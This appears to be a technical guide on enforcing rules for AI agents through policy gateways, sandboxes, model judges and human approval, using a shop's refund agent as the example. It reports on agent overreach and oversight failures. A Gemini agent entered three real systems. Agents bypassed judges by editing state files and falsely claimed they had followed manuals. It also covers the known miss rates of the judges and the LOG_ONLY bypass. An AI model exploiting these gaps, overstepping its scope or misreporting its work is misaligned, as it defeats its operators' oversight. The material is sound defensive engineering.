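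The error may be less helpful than the hook's answer. Classmethod's *When an InternalServerException occurs after linking a Policy Engine* shows an error for a call that no policy permits, and it contains only a statement that policy enforcement disallowed the call. The agent's software can add that a manager needs to approve the refund, or the prose rules file can include an explanation of R2 for the model.

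For complete mediation, the refund tool should accept requests only from the gateway, because a direct connection from the agent's software would skip every policy. Local file edits and shell commands need a separate check, since they don't go through the gateway.

On AWS, rules about earlier calls depend on a session ID that the agent's software must create and send. If the policy engine has such a rule and the ID is missing, the gateway rejects the request. A new ID in the middle of a chat would presumably start a new history, which is another reason to take R3's total from the payment database.

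Administrators need specific permissions in the shop's AWS account to change a policy or the gateway, and anyone who has them can also stop all enforcement with one setting. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that a gateway can attach its policy engine in `ENFORCE` or `LOG_ONLY` mode. In `LOG_ONLY` mode, the gateway records decisions but blocks nothing, even if every individual policy is active. Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* tested two refunds in this mode, and both went through, a $500 refund that the policy allowed and a $2,000 one that it didn't. The shop should set an alert for any change to the gateway's mode setting.

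Classmethod also reports that when the gateway's own role lacked permission to use the policy engine, a request to list the tools returned an internal error, so the agent would have had no tools to call. A layer that fails closed should behave this way, but the example covers only one configuration mistake. The shop should still test what its gateway does when the interceptor times out or the order database is unavailable.

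### What a sandbox covers

The operating system starts every program, opens every file and makes every network connection on a machine, so a sandbox can use it to limit what an agent can reach. Claude Code's sandbox normally lets commands change files only in the working directory, and it restricts their network access. Anthropic notes that these limits also apply to any script or program that a command starts.

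Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not file tools, MCP servers or hooks. Anthropic advises running the entire Claude Code process in a sandbox or container to restrict those as well. The built-in sandbox also fails open by default, so if it can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands without it. The setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` makes this a hard failure.

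This wider coverage matters because a tool call can have effects that don't appear in its arguments. The engineers' permission list allows `npm test` and requires approval for `git push`. If the project's test script also pushes code, a check on the tool call receives only `npm test` and allows it. The push happens in a program that `npm` starts, not in a separate tool call. The agent may have written that script earlier or found it in the project.

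### ActPlane's rules in the operating system

An ordinary sandbox restricts access to files and networks. It can't easily express a rule such as "run the tests before committing", and when it blocks something, the agent may receive only a generic error. Zheng and colleagues, whose classification of project rules showed how many depend on local context, built ActPlane to address both problems. An engineer, or the agent itself, writes rules in a small language:

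```
rule test-first:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
  if AGENT unless after exec "npm" "test" exits 0
  since write "src/**"
  because "Run the tests, then commit."
```

One rule lets the agent commit only if the tests have succeeded since the last change to the source code. ActPlane loads this rule into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Every program the agent starts inherits the `AGENT` label, so the rule also covers a commit made inside a script. Labels also spread through files and network connections. A program that reads a password file receives that file's label, and another rule can then stop the program from connecting to the internet.

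A rule can `block` an operation before it happens, `kill` the program afterwards, or just `notify` the agent with a message. An administrator loads the most important rules before the agent starts. The agent can add rules for itself during the task, but the kernel rejects any change that would weaken the administrator's.

To test the system, Zheng and colleagues selected 38 rules from 15 code repositories. For each rule, a model generated five traces, or recorded sequences of an agent's work. Two complied with the rule and three broke it: one through a direct tool call, one through a script, and one through a file whose purpose looked harmless. This gave 76 compliant traces and 114 violations. The researchers replayed each trace, let the agent continue for up to five more steps, and had a language model judge the outcome.

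The evaluation compared ActPlane with a model that approved or blocked each tool call, text patterns matched against tool calls, and FIDES, which tracks the flow of information between tool calls. It also tested ActPlane without its explanations.

| System | Violations after which the agent complied | Compliant traces it wrongly interfered with | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model filter | 44 of 114 | 28 of 76 | 48.4% |
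| Tool-call patterns | 38 of 114 | 28 of 76 | 45.3% |
| FIDES | 41 of 114 | 24 of 76 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 of 114 | 1 of 76 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 of 114 | 18 of 76 | 75.8% |

ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, compared with 34% to 40% for the three tool-call systems. A useful reason for a refusal matters at this level too. With explanations, the agent returned to compliance after 97.7% of detections. Without them, ActPlane detected nearly as many violations, but the agent returned to compliance after only 31.4% of detections.

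The overall scores depend heavily on the choice of traces. Two thirds of the violations used a script or a disguised file, which the researchers included because tool-call checks have trouble with them. On direct violations, all the systems performed about equally well. The support agent can't run scripts, so it would gain much less from ActPlane than a coding agent would.

Detecting a violation also doesn't always prevent it. When a model translated a larger set of 607 project rules into ActPlane's language, 66% of the resulting clauses used `notify`, which lets the operation go ahead. An agent can often repair a premature commit after being notified, but a notification doesn't reverse a refund.

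False interventions occurred in nearly a quarter of the compliant traces, which is a serious weakness. Most came from rules that were too broad. The version without explanations used the same engine but interfered with only one compliant trace, so many of the 18 false interventions may have been mistaken messages that led the agent away from permitted work. One round of corrections to the rules raised detection to 94.7%, but Zheng and colleagues based the corrections on violations the rules had missed, then tested the new rules on the same traces.

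The checks themselves were cheap. With 32 rules loaded, replaying an agent's work took 1.9% longer, and compiling the Linux kernel took 6.5% longer.

### What the operating system can't tell about a refund

Zheng and colleagues also tested ActPlane on 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks, and ActPlane stopped 78 of those. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. The unsafe behavior it missed in the other 28 tasks included harmful chat messages, harmful file contents, and changes inside another service, such as a database.

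A refund belongs with the last group. The operating system on the agent's machine can detect a connection to the shop's server, but a $9 refund and a $900 refund both appear as encrypted data sent to the same address. It also has no information about who owns the order or whether a manager has approved the payment. An operating-system rule therefore can't enforce the $200 limit, but the shop could use one to stop the agent from contacting the payment service directly, which would leave the refund tool as the only route.

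### Limiting the agent's credentials

A program needs a credential, such as a secret key, to contact the payment service. If the agent's software holds a key that permits every kind of payment, anyone who obtains the key can skip the hook, the gateway and the refund tool. The shop should instead use a key that permits only refunds and keep it in the refund tool. Simon Willison, in *How we contain Claude across products*, quotes Anthropic's similar reasoning that nobody can steal a credential from a sandbox it never enters.

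The shop can also create a short-lived token after each successful identity check. The token would name one customer, and the order and refund tools would accept requests only for that customer. This would enforce R4, because no token exists before the check. It would also enforce most of R1, because the model can't change the customer in the token. These protections would still work if the hook crashed.

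The service that receives a credential decides what the credential permits, so it normally rejects an expired one. A credential that is too broad works for anyone who has it until somebody revokes it. Payment services may also offer only coarse permissions. A key might allow refunds but have no way to require a manager's approval for those above $200.

Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* describes a cybersecurity exercise in which a configuration error gave a Gemini agent internet access. The agent entered three real systems before it recognised the mistake and stopped. Ariel Assaraf, head of the monitoring company Coralogix, argues in the article that the test needed network isolation, a list of permitted targets, scoped credentials and an independent check before each action. His company sells tools in this area, but the incident does illustrate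 why it is unwise to rely on one barrier for a high-risk action.

### A place for each of the shop's rules

For most of its rules, the shop should put the final check in its own tools, because they have access to the records and every caller must go through them. A hook or gateway can evaluate the same policy earlier and give the model a useful reason when a call is refused. The tools and the hook or gateway should share one policy engine, so that a change to the $200 limit takes effect everywhere at once. R2 suits the gateway well, because management may change the limit often and several agents may need to follow it.

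| Rule | Main check | Second barrier | Why there |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: own orders only | Refund tool | Token limited to one customer | The tool can look up the order's owner |
| R2: manager above $200 | Gateway, with approval records from the shop | Refund tool | Management can change one policy for all agents |
| R3: $500 a day | Refund tool | Gateway, using the payment records | The tool can check and reserve the amount in one step |
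| R4: identity check first | Refund tool | No token before the check succeeds | The shop's software controls the session |
| R5: customer data only to its owner | Order and email tools | Sandbox that blocks other outgoing connections | The tools can fix both the customer and the address |
| R6: compensation only on request | None of the five can fully enforce it | Claim form, checked by a separate compensation tool | The rule depends on the conversation |

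## Model judges and human approval

R6 still has no reliable check, because applying it requires interpreting the conversation. Suppose a customer writes, "The mug came three days late, and it was a birthday present." The agent apologises and proposes a $20 payment through the shop's separate compensation tool. The customer is verified, the order is theirs and the amount is small, so the call passes every fixed check. Whether it breaks R6 depends on whether the complaint counts as a request.

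The shop can have a model judge read the chat and decide, or it can ask a manager to decide. It can also change the procedure so that nobody has to interpret the chat, as it does with the claim form.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides a call

Auto mode, in which a model judge takes over most of Claude Code's permission prompts, is a well-documented example. Anthropic built it because frequent prompts had led users to stop reading them, and users accepted 93% of them. It handles a call in four steps:

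1. **Fixed rules settle what they can.** The user's permission rules apply first. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without the judge, and so do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. Auto mode suspends allow rules that are broad enough to run any code, such as one for every `python` command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the judge.
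2. **A fast filter answers yes or no.** The judge receives the remaining calls, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. Its instructions for this pass tell it to block when in doubt.
3. **A reasoning stage reviews what the filter flagged.** The same model receives the same input, but now reasons before it answers. It compares the call with more than 20 block rules, then with a list of exceptions, then with what the user asked for.
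4. **The software runs the call or returns a refusal.** The refusal includes the reason, so a false block usually costs the agent one retry. If refusals pile up in an automated job with no person to take over, the software ends the process.

The judge is instructed to evaluate what a call would do, regardless of how the command looks. If the agent writes and runs a script, the judge considers the script's contents. A project's settings can affect whether the judge replaces an engineer's approval prompts. Soldani notes that if a project's settings file specifies auto mode, Claude Code ignores that value and uses its built-in default instead of the engineer's own. The built-in default is now also auto mode, so an engineer who wants approval prompts in the terminal can select Manual mode with a command-line flag, which takes priority.

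The software gives the judge only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's messages because the agent might argue for a bad call, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved it. It also removes tool results because planted instructions usually arrive there.

Anthropic tested other selections. Including the agent's messages and the tool results made the judge worse on overeager actions. With tool calls alone, the judge missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. With the chosen selection, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the judge can't determine whether the agent found the identifier in a search or made it up.

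*Shall We Approve?* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach for coding agents. Its system runs a command, gives a model judge a report of the actual effects, and rolls the changes back if the judge blocks them. The judge receives tool results, with an instruction to treat them only as evidence. This method could reveal damage that the command's text doesn't show, but it wouldn't suit the shop, which can't roll back a payment.

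For R6, the shop's judge would need different text from what auto mode's judge receives. Suppose the agent writes, "Would you like $20 for the trouble?" and the customer answers, "Yes, please." Without the agent's messages, the judge would receive only a complaint, a "Yes, please" and a $20 payment, and it could easily mistake the answer for a request. It therefore needs every agent message the customer has read, but not the agent's private reasoning.

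The judge also has to treat consent differently, because a customer can't authorise spending the shop's money. Michael and Roesner warn that a customer-service agent must not let a user's intent determine that user's permissions. Compensation under R6 requires a request from the customer, but the request doesn't entitle the customer to any particular amount.

### How often the judge is wrong

Anthropic published these results in March 2026, when the judge ran on its Sonnet 4.6 model:

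| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless call blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous call missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous call missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes nearly all the false blocks, but it also lets through some dangerous calls that the filter had caught. The 17% figure is the most useful for ordinary work but also the least certain, because it is based on only 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later review flagged it, so they leave out any harm that nobody noticed.

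In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger correctly but treated a vague request as consent. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the judge accepted this as permission to overwrite the change's history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

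The same mistake would undermine R6, because almost any complaint contains something that resembles a request. Management can define what counts as a request. For example, the customer might have to mention money, a voucher or a discount before the agent does, so "I expect better than this" would not be enough.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for work on software systems, each with a clear goal but an unclear scope or risk. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

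Part of the problem was the first step, which never sends the judge edits inside the project folder. These edits made up 36.8% of the 253 actions. When the usual command wasn't available, agents often edited a file that recorded the system's state, which had the same effect but wasn't checked. The judge also did badly on the 160 actions it did receive. It blocked 29.7% of those that went too far and 31.9% of those that didn't, so these verdicts were almost useless for telling the two apart.

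Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests, and they attribute the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload. The test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has changed the judge since. The test still gives the shop a reason to make the judge's question as definite as possible.

More recently, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, tested five guardrails on calls that an agent might make but usually doesn't. For each of the 97 legitimate tasks in AgentDojo, they constructed calls that the task didn't need. In one task, the user asks the agent to raise a rent payment, and an unneeded call redirects a different standing payment to a stranger. They weighted the calls by harm, from 1 for a needless read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or other people.

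| Guardrail | How it decides | Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | A model judges each call | 8% | −11.3 points |
| CaMeL | Code tracks where data came from | 9% | −21.6 points |
| Progent | Code applies rules that a model writes for the task | 10% | 0.0 points |
| AC4A | Code applies a policy that a model writes for the task | 11% | −35.1 points |
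| Auto mode | A model judges each call | 30% | −3.4 points |
| List of the tools each task needs | Code matches tool names | 36% | Not tested |

The first four results are too close to rank, but auto mode clearly allowed more, partly because it is meant to block destructive, irreversible or outward-reaching actions and not every unnecessary one. It also blocked the smallest share of calls that the tasks were entitled to make, at most 2.5% of a shared set, compared with 5% to 32% for the others.

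Permission Assistant is also a model judge, so a judge can be much stricter than auto mode if its builder accepts more refusals. Progent did well on both measures. A model wrote its rules, but ordinary code enforced them. The agent completed as many tasks as it did without the guardrail.

These percentages depend on the researchers' view of what each task needs, because AgentDojo's grading could confirm only 27% of the labels. The setup for auto mode was also artificial, since Sharma and colleagues used the system prompt to make the agent propose each call. When they put the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. Allowing them may be reasonable when users manage their own accounts, but at the shop it would let customers approve their own payments.

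### Judging calls against a company's own rules

Anthropic wrote most of auto mode's criteria, although users can edit them. Google offers a judge for rules that a company writes itself. Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes the feature, which was in preview in November 2026. A model at an enforcement point outside the agent compares each proposed call with the company's written rules and the user's request. If the call fails either comparison, the software replaces the agent's response with a denial and logs the judge's reasons.

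Google's example is a finance team's agent with one rule, which lets unreleased quarterly results go only to addresses within the company:

| Proposed call | Written rule | User's request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email the results to the company's controller | Passes | Passes | Run |
| Email them to an outside investor | Fails | Not needed for the denial | Block |
| Delete draft forecasts, as hidden text in a document instructs | No rule permits deletions | Fails | Block |

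The shop could enter R6 as it stands. Comparing the call with the user's request would also help if a note on an order told the agent to email other customers' records, because the customer in the chat never asked for that. The comparison wouldn't help enforce R1, though, because if a customer asks for a refund on somebody else's order, the call matches the request.

Google warns that the judge's verdicts can vary, and it recommends using other controls alongside the judge and doing a dry run before enforcement. Auto mode's verdicts also vary, and between 4% and 5% of them changed when Sharma and colleagues repeated an identical test. Google's judge can use only facts in the conversation, the agent's instructions or the rules, so a company whose rule depends on an earnings date has to include that date in one of them. The feature doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which reach the user piece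 by piece as the model produces them. Many chat services stream their responses, so the shop would have to check whether its own does before relying on the feature.

A company with a long manual might want to give the judge the whole document. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, measured how well models cope with that. Their benchmark pairs each of 1,000 conversations with three policies of increasing difficulty, and the model has to name every rule that the conversation breaks. These are the results for GPT-5.5, which had the best overall score among the ten general-purpose models tested:

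| Policy | Average number of rules | Exactly the right rules named | Disagreement with the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16 | 54.0% | 10.3% |
| With exceptions and conditions | 29 | 35.3% | 15.3% |
| The same structure in invented terms | 33 | 12.9% | 30.8% |

The last column gives the share of rules on which the model and the answer key disagreed, counting only rules that at least one of them marked as broken. This measure is fairer for the shop, where a conversation broke about six rules on average, because a single mistake about any of them made the whole answer count as wrong in the previous column.

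Judging one rule at a time, with only the relevant parts of the policy, helped when rules had exceptions. On the middle level, this raised GPT-5.5's share of exactly right answers from 35.3% to 51.5%. The share for GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, a smaller model built for such checks, rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. GPT-5.5 did not improve on the other two levels. The shop should therefore probably ask its judge about R6 alone and include any exceptions in the question.

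Zhang and colleagues also examined the errors and found that models often matched a word in the conversation without checking who had used it or whether the speaker had denied it. A customer who writes "I'm not after compensation, I just want you to know" could trigger that mistake under R6. The models also frequently applied exceptions whose conditions weren't met.

The benchmark covers conversations, not tool calls. Other language models wrote and labelled it, and people checked samples, so some of the labels are wrong. Models newer than GPT-5.5 may do better. The shop can test a judge on its own chats by having a manager label a few hundred complaints and comparing the judge's answers with those labels.

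### What people approve

A manager who reads a complaint in the chat would probably understand it better than a model does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares the model judge with human reviewers. The company paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

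The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved and would have allowed only six that the testers stopped. The testers also got worse over a session, blocking about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the test conditions favored the judge. The testers had no project of their own to protect, and the planted commands were obviously dangerous, whereas most of the judge's known mistakes concern whether the user has consented. The comparison also omits how many harmless commands each side blocked. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the judge is better than constant prompts but points out that 11% of the planted commands would still have run. He wants more independent confirmation and prefers to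 keep an agent away from data and tools that could do harm. He also worries about a malicious software package that a project's own instructions present as a normal part of running its tests, so that the command looks routine.

Anthropic also reports results from outside firms that it worked with or commissioned. After Apollo Research attacked the judge and Anthropic strengthened it, the share of attacks that the judge missed fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even without any permission checks, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the test shows little about what the judge adds.

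In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so the high rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. People may review more seriously when they are asked about a whole approach at once.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them, and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which suggests that a prompt should make such effects prominent.

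### Letting users write the rules

People who tire of individual prompts could make the decisions in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond what the tasks required, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

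One group approved each action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group chose a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data.

| Design | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts for unrequested actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
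| Person approves every action | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| Model reviews first | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| Person writes rules first | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

The rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision to a later prompt. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when prompted, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. Every private-data action in the simulation was unrequested, so a "never" rule for private data would not have blocked anything participants had requested, but 23 of the 35 chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". Participants in this group still felt as much in control as those in the other groups.

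The study can't show why people with rules approved more, because they were prompted only about the categories they had marked "ask". The four categories were also broad, and no real money or messages were at risk. After correction for multiple comparisons, the rules group was reliably worse than the group that approved everything, but not reliably worse than the group with the model.

Sending doubtful calls to a person adds protection only if that person refuses some of them. In the middle row, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, along with three of the 11 necessary ones. The participants then approved 46% of the unrequested actions. If the software had refused everything the model flagged, it would have blocked all seven unrequested actions, but also the three necessary ones.

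People who approved every action did far better here than Anthropic's testers (60% against 13.6%). They made only 18 decisions and read plain descriptions of each action, while the testers read commands in the middle of other work. Either difference could explain much of the gap, but no study has varied them separately.

Commercial products give users few alternatives to prompts and model judges. Michael and Roesner examined five of them in May and June 2026 and found that most switched between frequent prompts and automatic review that users could barely control. When they set a permission to "Needs approval" in Claude's chatbot, the agent still created an email draft without asking. They could prevent this only by blocking the tool. Codex had a clear switch for its automatic reviewer, but the switch applied to every tool in the session. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action a permission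 covered and offered no way to approve any in advance.

Of the 21 research proposals in Michael and Roesner's survey, 12 keep the user's work low, 11 have formally grounded rules, and 12 use deterministic enforcement, in which they include asking the user, but none does all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, which most of the commercial agents allowed.

### When to ask a person, a model or neither

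A team should first automate every decision it can, because approval prompts for routine tool calls use up the attention reviewers need for difficult ones. The remaining decisions depend on who has the authority, how much harm a mistake would do, and whether anyone can reverse it.

| Kind of call | Who decides | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Code can check the condition | Neither | R1, R3, R4, and R5 in its stricter form |
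| No circumstances would justify the call | Neither: always deny | Emailing the full customer list |
| The rule requires someone's authority | A person | Refunds above $200 under R2 |
| The answer depends on meaning, and a mistake is cheap | A model | $20 in compensation under R6 |
| The answer depends on meaning, and a mistake is expensive | A person, after a model has screened the call | $150 in compensation under R6 |

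Anthropic's auto mode similarly has a category of hard denials, such as sending secrets to an outside address, that the judge should never approve even if the user asks. For high-stakes changes to live systems, the company still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves.

For small payments under R6, the judge would get the customer's messages and the agent's visible replies, and be asked whether the customer requested compensation before the agent mentioned it. If the answer is no or unclear, or if the judge fails to respond, the software refuses the payment and the agent carries on with the complaint. The customer can still use the claim form, so a wrong refusal means a few minutes of extra work for them, while a wrong approval costs the shop $20. If the shop is willing to send everyone to the form, it doesn't need the judge for payments. It would still need one to check replies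 for promises, and the software would have to hold each reply until the judge had answered.

A manager who approves large refunds should receive few requests, each showing the amount, the customer's recent refunds, the reason, and a warning that the shop can't recover the money. Salerno and colleagues recommend making it clear whether an action is reversible, and distinguishing a refusal of one action from a refusal of the whole approach. A manager might reject a $240 refund but accept a replacement machine, so the agent needs to know whether the manager has refused only the refund or the whole approach.

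After a few months, the shop may notice that managers approve nearly every refund between $200 and $250 and consider letting the agent issue them without approval. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises extending an agent's authority one class of action at a time, because a good record with one class is not evidence of reliability with another. It also cautions that approvals may reflect the reviewer's habits more than the quality of the proposals. The shop should check whether a sample of the approved refunds was right before raising the limit in R2.

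## Testing a guardrail configuration

The shop has to check that the guardrail layer returns the right decisions before enforcing its rules, and again whenever management changes something like the $200 limit. Tests that send calls straight to the enforcement point, without a language model, take seconds and nearly always give the same result, so the shop should run them before the slower tests with a whole agent.

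### Twelve calls with known answers

The first test is a table of calls whose correct outcomes management has agreed on. Except where a row differs, Ana is the verified customer, the order is hers, and she has had no refunds today.

| | Rule | Proposed call | Decision | What must be true afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R1 | Refund $40 | Allow | One $40 refund |
| 2 | R1 | Refund $40 on Ben's order | Deny | No refund |
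| 3 | R1 | Refund $40 on a guest's order with no owner on file | Deny | No refund |
| 4 | R2 | Refund $200 | Allow | One $200 refund |
| 5 | R2 | Refund $200.01 | Ask | No refund, one case for a manager |
| 6 | R2 | Refund $240 after a manager approved this refund | Allow | One $240 refund |
| 7 | R3 | Refund $120 after $380 today | Allow | Today's total is $500 |
| 8 | R3 | Third $190 refund today | Deny | Today's total is still $380 |
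| 9 | R4 | Refund $40 before the identity check | Deny | No refund |
| 10 | R5 | Email Ana's order to the address on her account | Allow | One email |
| 11 | R5 | Email Ana's order to another address | Deny | No email |
| 12 | R6 | Pay $20 after the agent offered it and Ana wrote "Yes, please" | Deny | No payment |

Rows 4 and 5 test the boundary of R2, and row 5 would expose a weakness in the earlier Cedar examples, which used whole dollars. If the shop's software rounds $200.01 down to 200 before it calls Cedar, the refund runs without a manager. The shop should store amounts in cents and compare them with 20,000. R3 also has a time boundary, so the suite needs refunds just before and just after midnight. The suite also needs rows for missing, zero and negative amounts, because a refund of −$100 would lower the day's total if the tool accepted it.

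Where possible, a test call meant to be refused should break only one rule. If row 8 used Ben's order, R1 would refuse the refund, and the test would pass even if R3 were missing. Row 12 depends on a model judge whose verdict can vary, so one correct answer is weak evidence that the rule works. The shop needs a large set of labelled chats to test that rule.

### Checking that no money moved

The tests need a stand-in payment service that records every request it receives, and that record must be empty after the guardrail denies a refund. Checking the log for a denial isn't enough, because the refund may still have run. A gateway in `LOG_ONLY` mode, for example, logs the denial and lets the payment through.

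Arcjet's *Agent guards testing and reference*, the documentation for a commercial guard, likewise tells developers to check both the decision and the side effect. Arcjet's test client evaluates no rules, and its wrappers block a tool call when no rule has been evaluated, so a test that checks only that no refund happened would pass even without a policy. Row 1 would fail, which is one reason to include calls that should succeed.

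A refusal can have side effects. In Arcjet, a call that one rule denies can still count against another rule's rate limit. If the shop's layer worked that way, a refused refund on Ben's order would reduce what Ana can receive under R3, so the tests should check the day's total after every refusal. Ariel Assaraf of Coralogix told Help Net Security that his team's tests also require the block to leave a complete record of what the agent attempted.

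An agent's own report that it followed the rules can't replace these checks. In *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), which tests agents on long company manuals, agents ended nearly every failed run by stating that they had followed the manual.

A model judge that reads the transcript can miss violations too. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two people labeled 120 customer-service conversations, 11 of which contained a database change that should not have happened. Judges built on GPT-4.1 and its smaller version passed at least nine of these 11, and the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol passed six. With the policy in its prompt, Sol caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the labelers considered fully correct.

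A short program caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred. It caught them all largely because Im counted only unexpected changes among the 11. Of the 53 conversations with a wrong decision about a change, the program caught 24 and Sol without the policy caught 34. The program can't detect a change with the wrong content, so the shop's tests should check each refund's order and amount as well as count the refunds.

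### Changing a rule to test the tests

Rule coverage is the share of rules that at least one test exercises. The twelve rows cover all six rules, but a test can exercise a rule without being able to detect a fault in it.

Mutation testing directly measures how well tests detect faults in a policy. An engineer makes one small change to the policy, producing a mutant, and reruns the tests. If they all still pass, they can't detect that fault. *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023) lists both coverage and the share of mutants detected as measures of test quality. The mutants in *Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013) include permissions turned into prohibitions, prohibitions turned into permissions, and added rules that test the default.

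| Change to the shop's policy | Rows that fail |
|---|---|
| R2 applies from $200 instead of above $200 | 4 |
| R3 refuses a total of exactly $500 | 7 |
| R1 is missing | 2 and 3 |
| R4 is missing | None |
| R2 accepts an approval for a different refund | None |
| A new rule permits a store-credit tool | None |

Without R4, row 9 still passes because R1 refuses a refund that has no verified customer. The test can detect the missing rule if it also checks that R4 is among the policies Cedar lists as reasons for its decision. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly specifies an expected rejection reason for each mutant. The other two surviving mutants need new rows, one for a $240 refund with a manager's approval for a different refund and one for a call to a tool that no rule mentions.

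The shop also has to test each barrier separately. Its refund tool repeats several of the gateway's checks, so a fault in the gateway's copy of R1 could go unnoticed as long as the tool's copy works.

Ordinary test suites are especially weak at detecting lost prohibitions. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, made 1,084 mutants of ten agent systems and compared three suites, modelled on a developer's quick checks, random sampling and task-success tests. The suites caught 40% to 56% of the 177 mutants that let an agent make a forbidden call, and only 19% to 28% of the mutants that deleted a restriction but left the tool unusable.

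A suite with a test for every permission, restriction and handoff caught every mutant. The researchers guaranteed that result by counting only mutants that such tests could detect, and they also designed the weaker suites themselves. But the weaker suites caught fewer mutants for a reason that applies widely. Tests of normal work rarely push an agent towards a forbidden tool, and even an agent that has gained access to one may not use it. The shop should write at least one test per prohibition and send the forbidden call directly, without waiting for a model to propose it.

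Mutation tests of a policy run quickly because they need no model. In *Text2NGAC* (2026), which extracts access rules from text, a full set took about 18 seconds. The tests showed that the project's verifier missed every mutant of one kind, a gap the developers had not noticed before release.

### Replaying recorded sessions

Replaying real sessions tests combinations that nobody thought to put in a table. The replay sends the recorded tool calls through the policy again, with simulated tools in place of the real ones.

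Sigdel and Baral's March 2026 test suite stores each call with its arguments, context, budget, expected result and expected side effect, such as a modified file. The software turns some calls into misuse, for example by changing a file path, and also makes the tools fail. In the harsh setting, the base probabilities are 10% for a timeout, 15% for a temporary error and 5% for a partial write.

Fixed random seeds let an engineer repeat a failed run with the same faults. Five policies, five groups of tasks, three levels of tool failure and three seeds give 225 runs. A separate log records each decision under the same identifiers as the tool call, so the engineer can match the two.

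The injected failures show how a policy affects retries. Without a policy, the replay made 3.8 times the minimum number of calls, compared with 1.4 times under the strictest policy. Part of that drop probably came from the policy stopping runs early, since few tasks succeeded under it. For the shop, the most important case is a refund tool that pays and then times out, because a retry could pay the customer twice.

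When the shop replays last month's chats, it has to restore the records as they stood at the time of each call. With today's records, R3 would use the wrong daily totals. The records should also keep their full length. Im tested a model that checked proposed database changes against a conversation with each message cut to 800 characters. In one retail case, the order's status began at character 950, so the checker rejected a legitimate change five times. Short, invented test records would not have exposed this fault. About 59% of the retail tools' results were longer than 800 characters.

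A replay can also find correct outcomes that depended on luck. Suppose a customer says they booked a flight this morning, and the agent cancels it under a 24-hour rule without checking the date. The outcome is right only if the customer told the truth. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) ran guard code over finished airline conversations to find out which facts each data-changing call required, then searched the earlier tool calls for a lookup of those facts. Depending on the model, the agent had skipped a required lookup in 8% to 17% of the runs that changed data and ended correctly.

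### Breaking the check

The faults in Sigdel and Baral's suite affect the tools but not the check, so the suite doesn't test whether the layer fails closed. To test that, the shop has to break each part of its check and then propose a legitimate refund, such as row 1. A refund that the policy would deny anyway can't show how the layer handles the fault.

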